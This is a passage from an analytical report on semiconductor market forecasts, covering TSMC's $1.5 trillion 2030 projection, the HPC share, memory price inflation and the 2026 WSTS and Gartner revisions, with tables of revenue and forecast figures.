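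Higher prices fit the timing of the increase better. Nenni wrote that most of the 45% came from higher prices, particularly for memory but also for some of Nvidia's AI chips. Most reports of the Hsinchu speech left out Zhang's mention of memory prices, so readers took the forecast to be about AI demand, even though part of the increase came from higher prices for the same kinds of chips.

### What the slowdown after 2026 could mean

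Growth of 6 to 7% a year would be slow for the chip industry. TechInsights calculates average growth of 10.1% a year from 1979 to 2026, including downturns. The lower rate has several possible explanations, and TSMC hasn't said which it had in mind.

Falling prices could hide healthy growth in the number of chips sold. Suppose $200 billion of the $1.17 trillion in 2026 comes from unusually high prices, and those prices return to normal by 2030. The rest of the market would then have to grow from $970 billion to $1.5 trillion, or 11.5% a year. Factories would be very busy even though total sales grew slowly, so slow sales growth would not mean weak demand for a foundry deciding how many wafers to make.

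The average could also hide a bust. If sales rose 20% in 2027 and fell 20% in 2028, the market would need two years of growth at nearly 16% to reach $1.5 trillion. That path has the same average as steady growth of 6.4%, but a company that opened a large factory in 2028 would be adding capacity while sales fell. Such a path is believable because sales fell as recently as 2023.

Or TSMC may have been cautious about the later years. Its annual report projects growth of about 10% a year for the chip market excluding memory. If the whole market grew at that rate from 2026, it would reach about $1.7 trillion in 2030, which is consistent with the forecast that sales will "exceed" $1.5 trillion.

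It seems most likely that TSMC was being cautious and chose a round number it felt sure of. The company kept using that number even after WSTS's June forecast for 2026 alone had reached it.

### Forecast, lower bound or target

A forecast in the ordinary sense is a best estimate, which may turn out too high or too low. A lower bound is only a minimum for the result. A target is a result somebody intends to achieve.

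TSMC's wording of the $1 trillion forecast has varied. In April 2023 it said the market would "approach" $1 trillion, and in May that it would "exceed" that figure. The November slides put it at "~$1 Trillion". Press reports have also varied. After Zhang's speech in May 2025, Taiwan News wrote that the market could total $1 trillion, while Focus Taiwan's *Semiconductor industry to grow by over 10% in 2025* (2025) wrote "over US$1 trillion". Reports of the 2026 forecast vary in the same way.

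The meaning of the growth rates above depends on whether $1.5 trillion is a best estimate or a lower bound. If it is a best estimate, TSMC expected a sharp slowdown. TSMC's actual expectation is unknown if the figure is a lower bound, because 6 to 7% is then only the slowest growth that would satisfy it. By Lee's account, the 2026 slides used the word "exceed", which favours the lower bound. But TSMC also divided the $1.5 trillion into shares, as one would with a best estimate.

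The forecast of "more than $1 trillion by 2030" will probably prove correct, since sales were set to pass that mark in 2026. But it gave only a lower bound, which is easy to meet in a booming market, and it was a poor guide for a customer deciding in 2023 how much factory capacity to reserve. The word "by" also makes a forecast easier to meet. If the market passed $1.5 trillion in 2026 and then fell to $1.2 trillion in 2030, it would have exceeded $1.5 trillion *by* 2030, though not *in* 2030.

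Both figures are forecasts, although some people have described the older one as a target. Bajarin (2023), in *Navigating the Path to a Trillion-Dollar Semiconductor Industry*, wrote that the industry had "set its sights" on $1 trillion and called it an ambitious goal. No one can set such a goal for the thousands of companies that buy and sell chips. According to 3D InCites, TSMC said in 2025 that the chips it makes would account for $500 billion of the $1 trillion. TSMC has some control over that part, because it can build factories and win customers.

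## AI and high-performance computing as a share of chip demand

TSMC forecasts that "AI and high-performance computing" will make up 55% of the chip market in 2030. This category is much wider than AI. TSMC sorts most of its revenue into five "platforms" according to the product a chip goes into: high-performance computing (HPC), smartphones, the Internet of Things, automotive, and digital consumer electronics such as televisions. In its annual report, TSMC defines HPC as covering PCs, tablets, game consoles, servers, mobile base stations "and more".

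### What counts as high-performance computing

Outside TSMC, "high-performance computing" (HPC) usually refers to supercomputers that model the weather or simulate physics. TSMC's list of HPC chips begins with AI accelerators, both GPUs and application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which each do one kind of job. The accelerators that cloud companies design for themselves are ASICs. The list also includes the main processors (CPUs) of PCs and servers, graphics chips for gamers, fast networking chips, and field-programmable gate arrays, whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure after manufacture.

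AI accelerators made up less than a third of TSMC's HPC revenue in 2025. C.C. Wei said on the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that accelerators brought in a "high-teens percent" of the company's revenue that year, while HPC as a whole brought in 58%. That works out to roughly $22 billion from accelerators and $49 billion from other HPC chips.

Some of the $49 billion is still related to AI. On Energy's blog post *TSMC's AI Accelerator Revenue Set to Skyrocket* quotes the definition of AI accelerators that TSMC adopted at the start of 2025, which covers GPUs, ASICs and HBM controllers for AI training and inference in data centres. It excludes the CPUs and network chips in the same data centres.

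In October 2025, Tom's Hardware called HPC a "broad and somewhat ambiguous category", ranging from cheap PC processors to the largest accelerators. The article's headline said AI and HPC made up two-thirds of TSMC's revenue, but HPC's share that quarter was 57%.

### What the 55% supports

People use the 55% figure to argue that AI drives most of the market's growth, that AI and HPC chips outsell smartphone chips, or that AI alone makes up more than half the market.

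TSMC expects smartphones to make up 20% of the 2030 market. AI and HPC would bring in nearly three times as much, a gap too large to be due to rounding.

Checking the claim about growth requires a starting share as well as a final one. Suppose AI and HPC had 45% of the $807 billion market in 2025, or $363 billion. To reach $825 billion in 2030, the category would have to add $462 billion, which is two-thirds of the whole market's growth. In a growing market, a category whose share is rising always accounts for a larger share of the growth than its final share of the market. The 55% therefore implies that AI and HPC together will drive most of the growth, as long as their share is rising. Zhang's account of AI taking over from smartphones makes little sense unless it is. The growth from AI alone can't be calculated from the 55%, because that figure also includes HPC.

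AI alone would exceed half the market only if everything else in the category made up less than five percentage points, or $75 billion a year. That includes PCs, tablets, consoles, base stations and every server that doesn't run AI, along with the memory inside them. AI may well pass half the market by 2030, but this forecast isn't enough to show that it will.

According to the Taipei Times, Zhang said in Hsinchu that the 55% contradicts the conventional idea that edge devices consume the most silicon. Edge devices are those used outside data centres, such as phones, cars and home appliances. But the 55% is a share of dollars, and edge devices could account for 45% of the dollars in 2030 and still use most of the silicon, because accelerators sell for far more per square centimetre than simple car chips. TSMC also counts PCs and tablets under HPC, although they are edge devices too.

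### TSMC's revenue by platform

HPC overtook smartphones at TSMC well before Zhang's speech. According to Zafar, HPC rose from 44% of revenue in the first quarter of 2023 to 52% in the second quarter of 2024. The later shares for 2024 and 2025 come from TSMC's January management report (TSMC, 2026), and the 2026 figures come from its quarterly results.

| Period | HPC | Smartphones | HPC revenue as a multiple of smartphone revenue |
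|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, full year | 51% | 35% | 1.5 |
| Q4 2024 | 53% | 35% | 1.5 |
| First half of 2025 (calculated) | about 60% | about 27% | 2.2 |
| Q3 2025 | 57% | 30% | 1.9 |
| Q4 2025 | 55% | 32% | 1.7 |
| Q1 2026 | 61% | 26% | 2.3 |
| Q2 2026 | 66% | 22% | 3.0 |
| Q3 2026 | 68% | 21% | 3.2 |

The dip in HPC's share in late 2025 is seasonal. Phone makers stock up for their autumn launches, and Tom's Hardware attributed a 19% jump in TSMC's smartphone revenue that quarter mainly to the iPhone 17. Comparisons of the same quarter in different years are therefore more reliable.

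Smartphone chips fell from 30% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 to 21% in the third quarter of 2026 because HPC revenue grew while smartphone revenue stayed nearly flat. Total revenue rose 41% to $46.72 billion, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Applying the shares to the totals gives smartphone revenue of about $9.9 billion in the earlier quarter and $9.8 billion in the later one. HPC revenue grew by two-thirds, from about $19 billion to $32 billion, and accounted for about 95% of the company's growth.

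### Why TSMC's mix differs from the world's

HPC's share of TSMC's revenue in late 2026 was already well above the 55% that TSMC forecasts for the world chip market in 2030. TSMC's share is not a reliable guide to the market's future share, because it covers only one company's sales.

The biggest difference between TSMC's revenue and the world chip market is memory. A June 2025 opinion piece in Semiconductor Engineering credited TSMC with essentially all the logic chips in AI data centres and none of the memory. Memory makers also sell to phone, PC and car companies, and all those sales count towards the world total. TSMC also earns most of its wafer revenue from advanced nodes, with 74% in 2025 coming from 7-nanometre technology and finer. Cars and connected devices use many chips from older nodes, often from companies such as Infineon that run their own factories. Automotive and the Internet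 of Things each brought in 5% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, half the share Zhang forecasts for each in the 2030 world market.

Prices have the opposite effect. World chip sales count the price Nvidia charges for its accelerators, while TSMC's revenue counts what Nvidia pays to have them made. Nvidia's margin is unusually high, so accelerators account for more, relative to other TSMC-made chips, in world sales than in TSMC's revenue. TSMC's revenue mix is therefore a good guide to which products are growing, but not to their share of the world market.

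### Gartner's count of AI data centres

Gartner's "AI data center ecosystem" category is closer to what people mean by AI. In August 2026, Gartner forecast that the category would account for 36.5% of world chip revenue in 2026 and more than 53% by 2030. Gartner says AI clusters need memory, CPUs, networking, power management, analog chips and optical connections, among other things. The category doesn't appear to include PCs or game consoles.

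Gartner's 36.5% figure casts doubt on the Semiconductor Engineering piece's estimate that AI data centres accounted for about half of all chip consumption in mid-2025. If Gartner is roughly right, their share was still well below 50% a year later, even after a major boom.

Gartner's figures also allow a rough test of the claim that AI drives most growth. Gartner expects the chip market to grow by $746 billion in 2026, to $1,555 billion, with AI data centres buying 36.5% of that total, or $568 billion. They surely bought more than $100 billion of chips in 2025, when Nvidia alone sold $125.7 billion worth. If they had bought only $100 billion, the increase in their purchases would be $468 billion, or 63% of the market's growth. The true share must therefore be lower, perhaps not much more than half. Much of the rest comes from higher prices for memory used in other products, such as phones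 and PCs. AI demand helped push those prices up, so it drove some of that growth indirectly.

Gartner expects AI data centres alone to account for 53% of chip sales in 2030, while TSMC's 55% for AI and high-performance computing (HPC) also covers PCs, tablets, consoles, base stations and ordinary servers. If both were right about the same market, those other products would share only about 2% of chip sales. The two companies evidently expect markets of different sizes. Gartner forecasts $1.94 trillion for 2027. If the market is at least that large in 2030, AI data centres would buy more than $1 trillion of chips, well above the $825 billion TSMC forecasts for AI and HPC together.

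### Training and inference

Chips in an AI data centre do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, software feeds a model huge quantities of text or other data, measures the errors in its predictions, and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce those errors. A large training run can occupy thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model for each request, so the computing it needs grows with the number of users and how much each one asks for.

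The Taipei Times reported that Zhang's data show training and inference each supplying half of the growth in 2026, with inference supplying far more than training by 2030. He presumably meant growth in demand for AI computing, because growth in the whole chip market would also include memory for phones and chips for cars. The split is also an estimate, because a cloud company can train a model on its accelerators one week and serve customers with them the next, and sales records don't distinguish between the two uses. Training now also involves a lot of inference, since developers have models produce many answers, grade them, and train on the results.

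The best argument for Zhang's forecast is the spread of agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps and use other software to do it. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei described a shift from a "query mode" to a "command and action mode" that uses more tokens. A person who asks a question gets one answer, but an agent told to fix a program may read dozens of files, try a change, run it, read the error message and try again, producing tokens throughout. In September, the Taipei Times (2026) reported an estimate that the world's inference systems were handling about 500 times as many tokens as in 2022.

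Chip demand is growing more slowly than that number suggests. TSMC puts the rise in demand for accelerator wafers from 2022 to 2026 at 11-fold. The comparison is loose, because wafers are also used for training and older accelerators keep working for years. Still, better chips and more efficient models must have greatly increased the number of tokens per wafer, and further improvements could do so again. But cheaper tokens encourage people to use more of them, so efficiency doesn't necessarily reduce demand for chips.

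Inference also changes which chips a data centre needs. An accelerator has to fetch the model's parameters from memory to produce each new token. According to the same Taipei Times report, data movement accounts for up to 60% of system activity in typical workloads, and accelerators run below 40% utilisation. A buyer may then gain more from faster memory and networking than from another accelerator, so growth in inference should benefit memory makers as well as TSMC.

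### Could AI revive phones, PCs and cars?

In a talk in Hsinchu, Ray Wan, TSMC's director of Asia-Pacific business, said AI was moving beyond the data centre into appliances, PCs, cars and smartphones, which would sense their surroundings and respond in real time (DIGITIMES, *TSMC symposium spotlights AI expansion, advanced packaging demand*, 2026). He also said phones are "gradually becoming personal AI assistants", according to Focus Taiwan.

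A phone that runs an AI model itself can respond without waiting for a network, but it needs a better processor. Chip sales could rise if people replaced their phones sooner or if each phone contained more expensive chips. TSMC expects edge AI to help sustain smartphone growth in the long term. It also expects electric drive and driver assistance to keep increasing the value of chips in each car.

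Phone shipments rose about 3% in 2025, but TSMC expected a decline in 2026 because memory was scarce and expensive. It also expected fewer PCs and flat or slightly lower car production, while server shipments grew by a low-teens percentage. In April Wei was "very mindful" of rising component prices. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) in July, he said those prices and economic uncertainty were already hurting consumer markets. At the end of August, a research director at the equipment association SEMI said PC and phone shipments were still under pressure. He called the boom concentrated, unlike past recoveries in consumer electronics that lifted the whole industry, according to udn's *AI改寫半導體成長曲線 SEMI上修預估值*.

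Expensive memory is a particular problem for Wan's argument. A phone has to hold an AI model in DRAM to run it, so a phone with a capable model needs more memory. The maker can raise the price and sell fewer phones, or fit less memory and use a weaker model. Data centres are competing with phones for memory, so demand for cloud AI may be holding back AI on phones for now.

Phones could still contain more valuable chips even if fewer are sold. TSMC's smartphone revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about the same as a year earlier, although the company expected phone shipments to fall that year. Phones with processors made on TSMC's 2-nanometre node were due later in the year, and those processors cost more to make. But TSMC's phone customers sell many of the most expensive models, whose buyers can best afford a price rise, so its revenue probably understates the trouble at the cheap end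 of the market. Cars are slightly more encouraging. TSMC's automotive revenue grew 23% from the second quarter to the third, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026), though it was still only 4% of the total.

### Two chips that test the categories

If Wan is right about phones, much of the benefit won't be counted in the 55%, because TSMC classifies a chip by the product it goes into, regardless of what the chip does.

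| Chip | TSMC's platform | TSMC's AI accelerator revenue | Gartner's AI data-centre share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU in an AI data centre | HPC | Yes | Yes |
| Server CPU that coordinates AI agents | HPC | Apparently not | Probably |
| Processor in a game console | HPC | No | No |
| Processor in a tablet that runs AI | HPC | No | No |
| Processor in a phone that runs AI | Smartphones | No | No |

The 55% leaves out some chips that people buy for AI and includes many bought for other purposes. If a phone transcribes and summarises a conversation on its own processor, that chip belongs to the smartphone platform, even if the owner bought the phone for that feature. If the phone sends the recording to a data centre, the chips that do the work count as HPC. A tablet could run the same model on a nearly identical processor, and that processor would count as HPC too.

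When an AI agent works on a task, an accelerator runs the model to determine the next step. Server CPUs then do much of the work, such as searching databases, running code the model has written and returning the results. Wei said in July that agents were causing a "resurgence" of CPUs in AI data centres, creating demand for silicon beyond that from accelerators. He added that TSMC was working with customers to balance wafer supply between CPUs and accelerators, because both need the same advanced nodes.

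Such a CPU counts as HPC, as it would in a payroll server. Whether it counts as AI depends on the measure. TSMC's 2025 definition of AI accelerators doesn't mention CPUs, so the more work agents run on CPUs, the more that measure understates AI's share of TSMC's revenue. On the July call, an analyst asked Wei to update the growth forecast for AI chips, and TSMC's head of investor relations also asked whether accelerators now included the CPUs that agents need. Wei said growth was getting "stronger and stronger and stronger", but gave neither a number nor a definition.

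## Memory prices and the early passing of $1.5 trillion

On 1 December 2026, WSTS raised its forecast of chip sales in 2026 to $1.803 trillion, according to Libnanews (2026), a Lebanese news site. That is $300 billion more than the $1.5 trillion TSMC had presented in April as a figure for 2030. WSTS also forecast $2.599 trillion for 2027. A year earlier, it had expected sales of only $975 billion in 2026. Memory accounts for most of the difference, and most of the extra memory revenue comes from higher prices rather than more chips.

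### How the estimates for 2026 rose

Forecasts of 2026 chip sales were close together at the start of the year. WSTS (2026) described the market as approaching $1 trillion when it published its results for 2025, and TechInsights' *McClean Report February 2026* (2026) forecast sales of $1.047 trillion. In December 2025, WSTS had expected memory sales to grow 39% in 2026, not much faster than the 32% it expected for logic.

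On 8 April, Gartner forecast that the chip market would reach $1.32 trillion in 2026, because it expected memory revenue to nearly triple, and $1.55 trillion in 2027. Its forecast therefore had the market passing $1.5 trillion three years before the 2030 date that TSMC later gave. That same week, SIA was still projecting roughly $1 trillion for 2026, according to Evertiq's *Global semiconductor sales increase substantially in February* (2026). SIA's projections seem to follow those of WSTS, which prepares a full forecast only twice a year.

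WSTS raised its own forecast by more than $530 billion, to $1.511 trillion, on 2 June. JEITA explains that WSTS members worked from sales data up to March. Those sales were far above what the members had assumed in December, and they expected the trend to continue.

In August, WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026) gave a total of $1.655 trillion for the year. WSTS stressed that this was not a new forecast, because it had replaced its second-quarter forecast with actual sales and kept June's growth rates for the later quarters. It also called the June forecast "largely confirmed", although the updated total was $144 billion higher. Gartner forecast $1.555 trillion the same month.

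| Date | Forecaster | Total for 2026 | Memory | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2025 | WSTS | $975 billion | $295 billion | $681 billion |
| 24 February 2026 | TechInsights | $1,047 billion | – | – |
| 8 April 2026 | Gartner | $1,320 billion | $633 billion | $687 billion |
| 22 April 2026 | TSMC | about $1,170 billion | – | – |
| 2 June 2026 | WSTS | $1,511 billion | $804 billion | $707 billion |
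| 24 August 2026 | Gartner | $1,555 billion | $837 billion | $718 billion |
| 1 December 2026 | WSTS | $1,803 billion | $1,023 billion | $780 billion |

Until the autumn, forecasters changed little except their estimates for memory, which nearly tripled from December to August. Their estimates for everything else stayed between $681 billion and $718 billion over those months, and IDC (2026), another market research firm, was in the same range in April with $693.5 billion. Memory accounts for 88% of the $828 billion that WSTS added to its 2026 forecast in a year.

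### Sales up to September

Actual sales leave little doubt that the market will end 2026 above $1.5 trillion. SIA's monthly figures, which use WSTS data, are three-month averages that smooth out the end-of-quarter peak in many companies' shipments. The spring figures come from SIA's *Global Semiconductor Sales Increase 11% Month-to-Month in April* (2026) and *Global Semiconductor Sales Increase 9.2% Month-to-Month in May* (2026), and those for July and August from Evertiq's *Global chip sales top $1 trillion in first eight months of 2026* (2026). The September figure comes from *Мировые продажи полупроводников в III квартале выросли на 24%* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ.

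| Three months ending in (2026) | Average monthly sales |
|---|---|
| January | $82.5 billion |
| February | $88.8 billion |
| March | $99.5 billion |
| April | $110.5 billion |
| May | $120.6 billion |
| July | $147.9 billion |
| August | $159.7 billion |
| September | $172.6 billion |

The three-month averages understate how fast sales were rising. The September average is about $13 billion higher than the August one. Only one month changed between them, with September replacing June, so sales in September must have been nearly $40 billion higher than in June.

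Chen (2026) reported in *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* that third-quarter sales were $517.7 billion, 24.1% more than in the second quarter. Added to the $702 billion that WSTS counted for the first half, this brings sales for the first nine months to about $1.22 trillion. If sales then merely stayed at the third-quarter rate, the year's total would have passed $1.5 trillion in the second half of November.

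At that flat rate, the year's sales would total about $1.74 trillion. For the year to reach WSTS's $1.803 trillion, fourth-quarter sales would have to be 10% to 13% higher than third-quarter sales, depending on which revision of the first-half figures is used. That would be the slowest quarterly growth since the start of the year. For Gartner's August estimate to be right, sales would have to fall by about a third in the fourth quarter. Gartner and WSTS count the market differently, but that difference is much too small to explain the gap.

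### Why memory ran short

AI data centres use HBM in accelerators, ordinary DRAM for the CPUs beside them, and NAND flash in storage drives. IDC forecast in April that DRAM revenue would nearly triple in 2026 to $418.6 billion, and attributed this to demand from large cloud companies and other builders of AI infrastructure for both HBM and ordinary server DRAM.

HBM and ordinary DRAM use the same supply of wafers, so a memory maker that assigns more wafers to HBM has fewer left for phones, PCs and ordinary servers. Each HBM wafer also yields fewer gigabytes than an ordinary DRAM wafer, because HBM chips need space for the vertical connections through the stack, and one faulty chip can spoil a whole stack.

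Suppose a gigabyte of HBM takes three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, and a factory that can make 100 million gigabytes of ordinary DRAM a month moves a fifth of its wafers to HBM. Its monthly output of ordinary DRAM falls by 20 million gigabytes, to 80 million, and it gains just under 7 million gigabytes of HBM.

Memory makers can't increase supply quickly. A new factory takes years to construct, equip and bring up to a good yield. They can add machines to existing buildings sooner, but equipment spending has grown much more slowly than sales. In June, SEMI (2026) expected spending on equipment for 300 mm memory factories to rise 29% to $52 billion in 2026 and then 11% to $57 billion in 2027. Based on WSTS's memory sales figures, this spending falls from about 18% of sales in 2025 to 5% in 2026. Memory makers have probably raised their spending plans since June,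 but machines they order now won't add to supply in 2026.

The same gap exists across the whole industry. SEMI (2026) reported on 3 December that third-quarter sales of chipmaking equipment were 45% higher than a year before. Chip sales rose 147% over the same period.

Memory sales fell 40% between 2021 and 2023, from $154 billion to $92 billion, according to JEITA's figures. After that drop, memory makers were reluctant to build factories in anticipation of an AI boom, though a factory started in 2023 would have been useful in 2026.

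Prices rise steeply in a memory shortage because most buyers can't do without the product. A cloud company that owns accelerators worth tens of thousands of dollars each loses more by leaving them idle than by paying double for memory. A phone maker can put somewhat less memory in each phone, but it can't leave memory out. Prices therefore keep rising until some buyers, mostly makers of cheap consumer products, give up. Gartner expected "memflation", its word for memory price inflation, to destroy or at least delay demand outside AI into 2028.

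HBM can't be the whole explanation, because Gartner expected NAND prices to rise even more than DRAM prices, and HBM contains no NAND. AI companies evidently need more storage too. Báo Mới's *Thị trường chip toàn cầu* (2026), a Vietnamese account of the December forecast, says that growth once concentrated in GPUs and HBM has spread to CPUs and NAND as more companies run AI agents.

The same article reports that many chipmakers have signed long-term agreements with customers, mainly for GPUs and memory. These agreements give memory makers more confidence to build, but PC makers cannot later buy output already promised to cloud companies. Gartner warned technology buyers in April to be cautious about agreeing to unfavourable prices beyond 2027.

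### How much of the increase is price

Revenue is price multiplied by volume, so any two of these figures give the third. Gartner's April release has enough data to do this calculation roughly for memory.

Gartner estimated that average prices in 2026 would be 125% higher than in 2025 for DRAM and 234% higher for NAND, or 2.25 and 3.34 times their 2025 levels. From the growth rates it published in August, DRAM made up about 73% of memory revenue in 2025 and NAND the other 27%, ignoring minor types. Weighting the two price increases by those shares gives an overall figure:

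0.73 × 2.25 + 0.27 × 3.34 ≈ 2.54

Gartner expected memory revenue to rise from $216.3 billion to $633.3 billion, a factor of 2.93. Dividing that by the 2.54-fold rise in prices gives 1.15, so the volume of memory sold would grow by about 15%. Higher prices alone would raise revenue to about $550 billion, accounting for roughly four-fifths of the increase Gartner forecast.

Gartner's August release doesn't update the price estimates. It says that DRAM revenue will rise 246.6% and NAND revenue 371.9%, which are easy to mistake for price increases but also include volume. Volume probably hasn't changed much since April, because factories can't expand that fast. If it still grows 15%, the later revenue forecasts imply much higher prices than Gartner expected in April:

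| Forecast for 2026 | Memory revenue compared with 2025 | Average memory price compared with 2025, if volume grows 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, April | 2.9 times | 2.5 times |
| Gartner, August | 3.8 times | 3.3 times |
| WSTS, December | 4.4 times | 3.9 times |

Even if volume grew by 30% rather than 15%, WSTS's forecast would still imply that the average price had more than tripled. WSTS attributes the growth to strong demand for fast, high-capacity memory in AI infrastructure and to sharply higher average selling prices, according to 聯合新聞網's *WSTS 估明年全球半導體產值將突破2.5兆美元 提早達到2030目標* (2026). But the table WSTS published in December has no forecast of the number of chips sold, as Libnanews points out, so outsiders can only estimate how much of the growth comes from volume and how much from price.

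An average price can also rise when buyers switch to more expensive products. HBM costs more per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM, so some of the apparent inflation may come from customers buying better memory. This effect is probably modest compared with the general price rise, since ordinary DRAM and NAND made up most memory sales in 2025.

At 2025 prices and with 15% more volume, memory sales in 2026 would be about $265 billion instead of $1,023 billion. The whole market would then be about $1.04 trillion, well short of the $1.5 trillion TSMC forecasts for 2030. On this estimate, roughly $760 billion of the $1.803 trillion comes from higher memory prices.

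### Prices in 2027

In April, Gartner expected memory prices to keep rising through 2026, though more slowly after the first half, with no meaningful relief until late 2027. In August, it expected memory makers to bring more capacity into use in 2027 but supply to remain tight. WSTS's December forecast has memory sales growing another 50% in 2027, to $1.535 trillion, which is more than TSMC forecast for all chips in 2030.

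Growth of 50% in 2027 is possible with a much smaller rise in prices during the year, because the 2026 average includes the early months, when memory was far cheaper than at the end of the year. Even if prices stayed at their December 2026 level throughout 2027, the 2027 average would be well above the 2026 average.

The same is true of the whole market. WSTS's forecast for 2026 implies fourth-quarter sales of $570 billion to $583 billion. Sales at that rate throughout 2027 would total about $2.3 trillion, nearly 30% more than in 2026. To reach $2.6 trillion, quarterly sales in 2027 would have to average only about 11% to 14% more than in the last quarter of 2026.

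The day WSTS released its forecast, analysts at DIGITIMES released a much lower one of $2.1 trillion for 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *研調估2027半導體產值破2兆美元 台積電市占衝71.3%* (2026). Their 2026 estimate was also lower, with memory at $961 billion.

| Forecast for 2027 | Memory | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSTS, June | $1,062 billion | $852 billion | $1,914 billion |
| Gartner, August | $1,076 billion | $864 billion | $1,940 billion |
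| DIGITIMES, December | $1,290 billion | about $810 billion | $2,100 billion |
| WSTS, December | $1,535 billion | $1,064 billion | $2,599 billion |

The DIGITIMES forecast of $2.1 trillion in sales for 2027 works out to an average of $525 billion a quarter, about the same as sales in the third quarter of 2026. The forecast therefore implies that quarterly sales will soon stop rising, even though its annual growth rate is 27%.

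### Growth outside memory

WSTS expects the market to grow by $1,008 billion in 2026, with memory accounting for $793 billion of that, or about 79%. It expects sales of everything else to rise 38%, from $566 billion to $780 billion, an increase that would stand out in most years.

Logic chips, which include AI accelerators, account for about three-quarters of that growth, with sales rising 55% to $464 billion. WSTS expects microprocessors and related chips to grow 27% and analog chips, which handle signals such as sound and voltage, to grow 20%. The boom in data centres has barely reached sensors, which go into many ordinary products and are expected to grow only about 1%.

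Prices have probably helped here too. Nenni wrote in April that foundries' wafer prices were stable but chip prices were not. He expected TSMC's revenue to grow 30% to 40% in 2026, less than the 45% that TSMC forecast for the whole market, and thought this could be the first year in which the industry outgrew TSMC. The DIGITIMES analysts later estimated that foundry revenue would grow 34.5% in 2026, to $262 billion. Both figures are a better guide to the growth in foundries' work than the market total is, because TSMC earns nothing when a memory maker raises its prices.

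WSTS forecasts that sales outside memory will pass $1 trillion in 2027. This is much less certain than the 2026 figures, because Gartner and DIGITIMES both expect less than $900 billion. But if WSTS is right, TSMC has also been too cautious about the part of the market it knows best, because its annual report implies sales outside memory of only $984 billion in 2030.

### How TSMC's figure fell behind

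Going from $1.803 trillion in 2026 to $1.5 trillion in 2030 would mean four years of decline:

(1,500 ÷ 1,803)^(1/4) − 1 ≈ −4.5% a year

Sales would have to fall nearly 17% a year for three years to go from WSTS's forecast for 2027 to $1.5 trillion in 2030. TSMC can't have meant to forecast a decline, since in April it expected sales of about $1.17 trillion in 2026 and growth after that.

TSMC may have meant $1.5 trillion as a cautious minimum, since it said the market would "exceed" that figure. If so, the forecast may well prove correct. But caution about 2030 doesn't explain why TSMC's estimate for 2026, a year already under way, was also too low.

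TSMC may instead have assumed that memory prices would return to normal by 2030. Subtracting the $984 billion implied by its annual report from $1.5 trillion leaves $516 billion for memory. If the volume of memory sold grew 15% a year from 2025, it would bring in about $463 billion in 2030 at 2025 prices. The $1.5 trillion forecast is therefore roughly consistent with memory prices falling back to slightly above their 2025 level. However, the calculation combines figures from different sources, and a coincidence is quite possible. According to one account of the Hsinchu speech, Zhang also named memory prices as a reason the 2030 market would be so large, which is hard to reconcile with a full return to normal. This explanation, too, does not account for the low estimate for 2026.

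Out-of-date information explains both numbers. When Zhang briefed journalists in April, the latest monthly figure was February's $88.8 billion, equivalent to $1.07 trillion a year, so $1.17 trillion looked reasonable. First-quarter sales then came to nearly $300 billion, equivalent to $1.19 trillion a year. The market would reach TSMC's estimate for 2026 even if it didn't grow for the rest of the year. On its usual schedule, SIA would have published the March figure in early May, before Zhang presented the same forecast in Hsinchu.

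TSMC was also poorly placed to notice that the market total was wrong. It makes no memory chips, and its customers mainly tell it how many logic wafers they want. Estimates for logic and other chips changed little in the first half of 2026, so TSMC may have seen no sign of the error in its own orders. Gartner's April forecast was public, but it was well above the others at the time.

TSMC most likely applied modest growth to a 2026 estimate that was already going out of date. It may have kept the growth modest partly because it expected lower memory prices. Applying the same growth to WSTS's latest figure for 2026 would give $2.3 trillion in 2030, but that result would be based on the assumption that 2026's extreme memory prices are permanent.

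Nenni's account of the April briefing includes no assumption about memory prices in 2030. TSMC had not updated its $1.5 trillion forecast by 3 July, when Zhang repeated it in Yokohama.

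## Other forecasts for 2030 and the reasons any of them could fail

By autumn 2026, forecasts for the 2030 chip market ranged from TSMC's $1.5 trillion to Bank of America's $3.2 trillion. Much of the gap comes from when each forecast was made, because sales rose so fast during 2026 that forecasts made in August started from a market hundreds of billions of dollars larger than those made in April.

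### Rival forecasts by date and definition

In April, Bank of America forecast chip sales of about $1.3 trillion in 2026 and $2 trillion in 2030, according to Ámbito's *Boom de chips*. A week after TSMC's press briefing, IDC's *Semiconductor Market to Surge Past the Trillion-Dollar Threshold* (2026) gave a base case of $1.75 trillion for 2030. In July, DIGITIMES analyst Huang wrote that AI could take the market beyond $2 trillion by 2030, citing a June forecast from WSTS that runs to 2027. On 31 August, a research director at SEMI, the equipment makers' association, said the market would "absolutely" pass $2 trillion in 2030, udn reported. Focus Taiwan's *Global chip market to exceed US$2 trillion by 2030* (2026) also reported the SEMI forecast.

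By mid-September, Bank of America had raised its 2030 forecast for the global chip market to $3.2 trillion. 金融界's *美银：2030年全球半导体行业TAM料达3.2万亿美元* (2026) describes the forecast as global. Asianet Newsable's *US Semiconductor Market Seen Nearly Doubling By 2030, BofA Says* (2026) describes it as a forecast for the US industry, but the bank's starting point of $1.7 trillion only makes sense for the whole world.

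| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Estimate for 2026 | Forecast for 2030 | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | April | $1.3 trillion | $2 trillion | 11% |
| TSMC | April | $1.17 trillion | over $1.5 trillion | 6% |
| IDC | April | $1.29 trillion | $1.75 trillion | 8% |
| DIGITIMES | July | $1.5 trillion (WSTS) | over $2 trillion | 7% |
| SEMI | August | over $1.5 trillion | over $2 trillion | 7% |
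| Bank of America | September | $1.7 trillion | $3.2 trillion | 17% |

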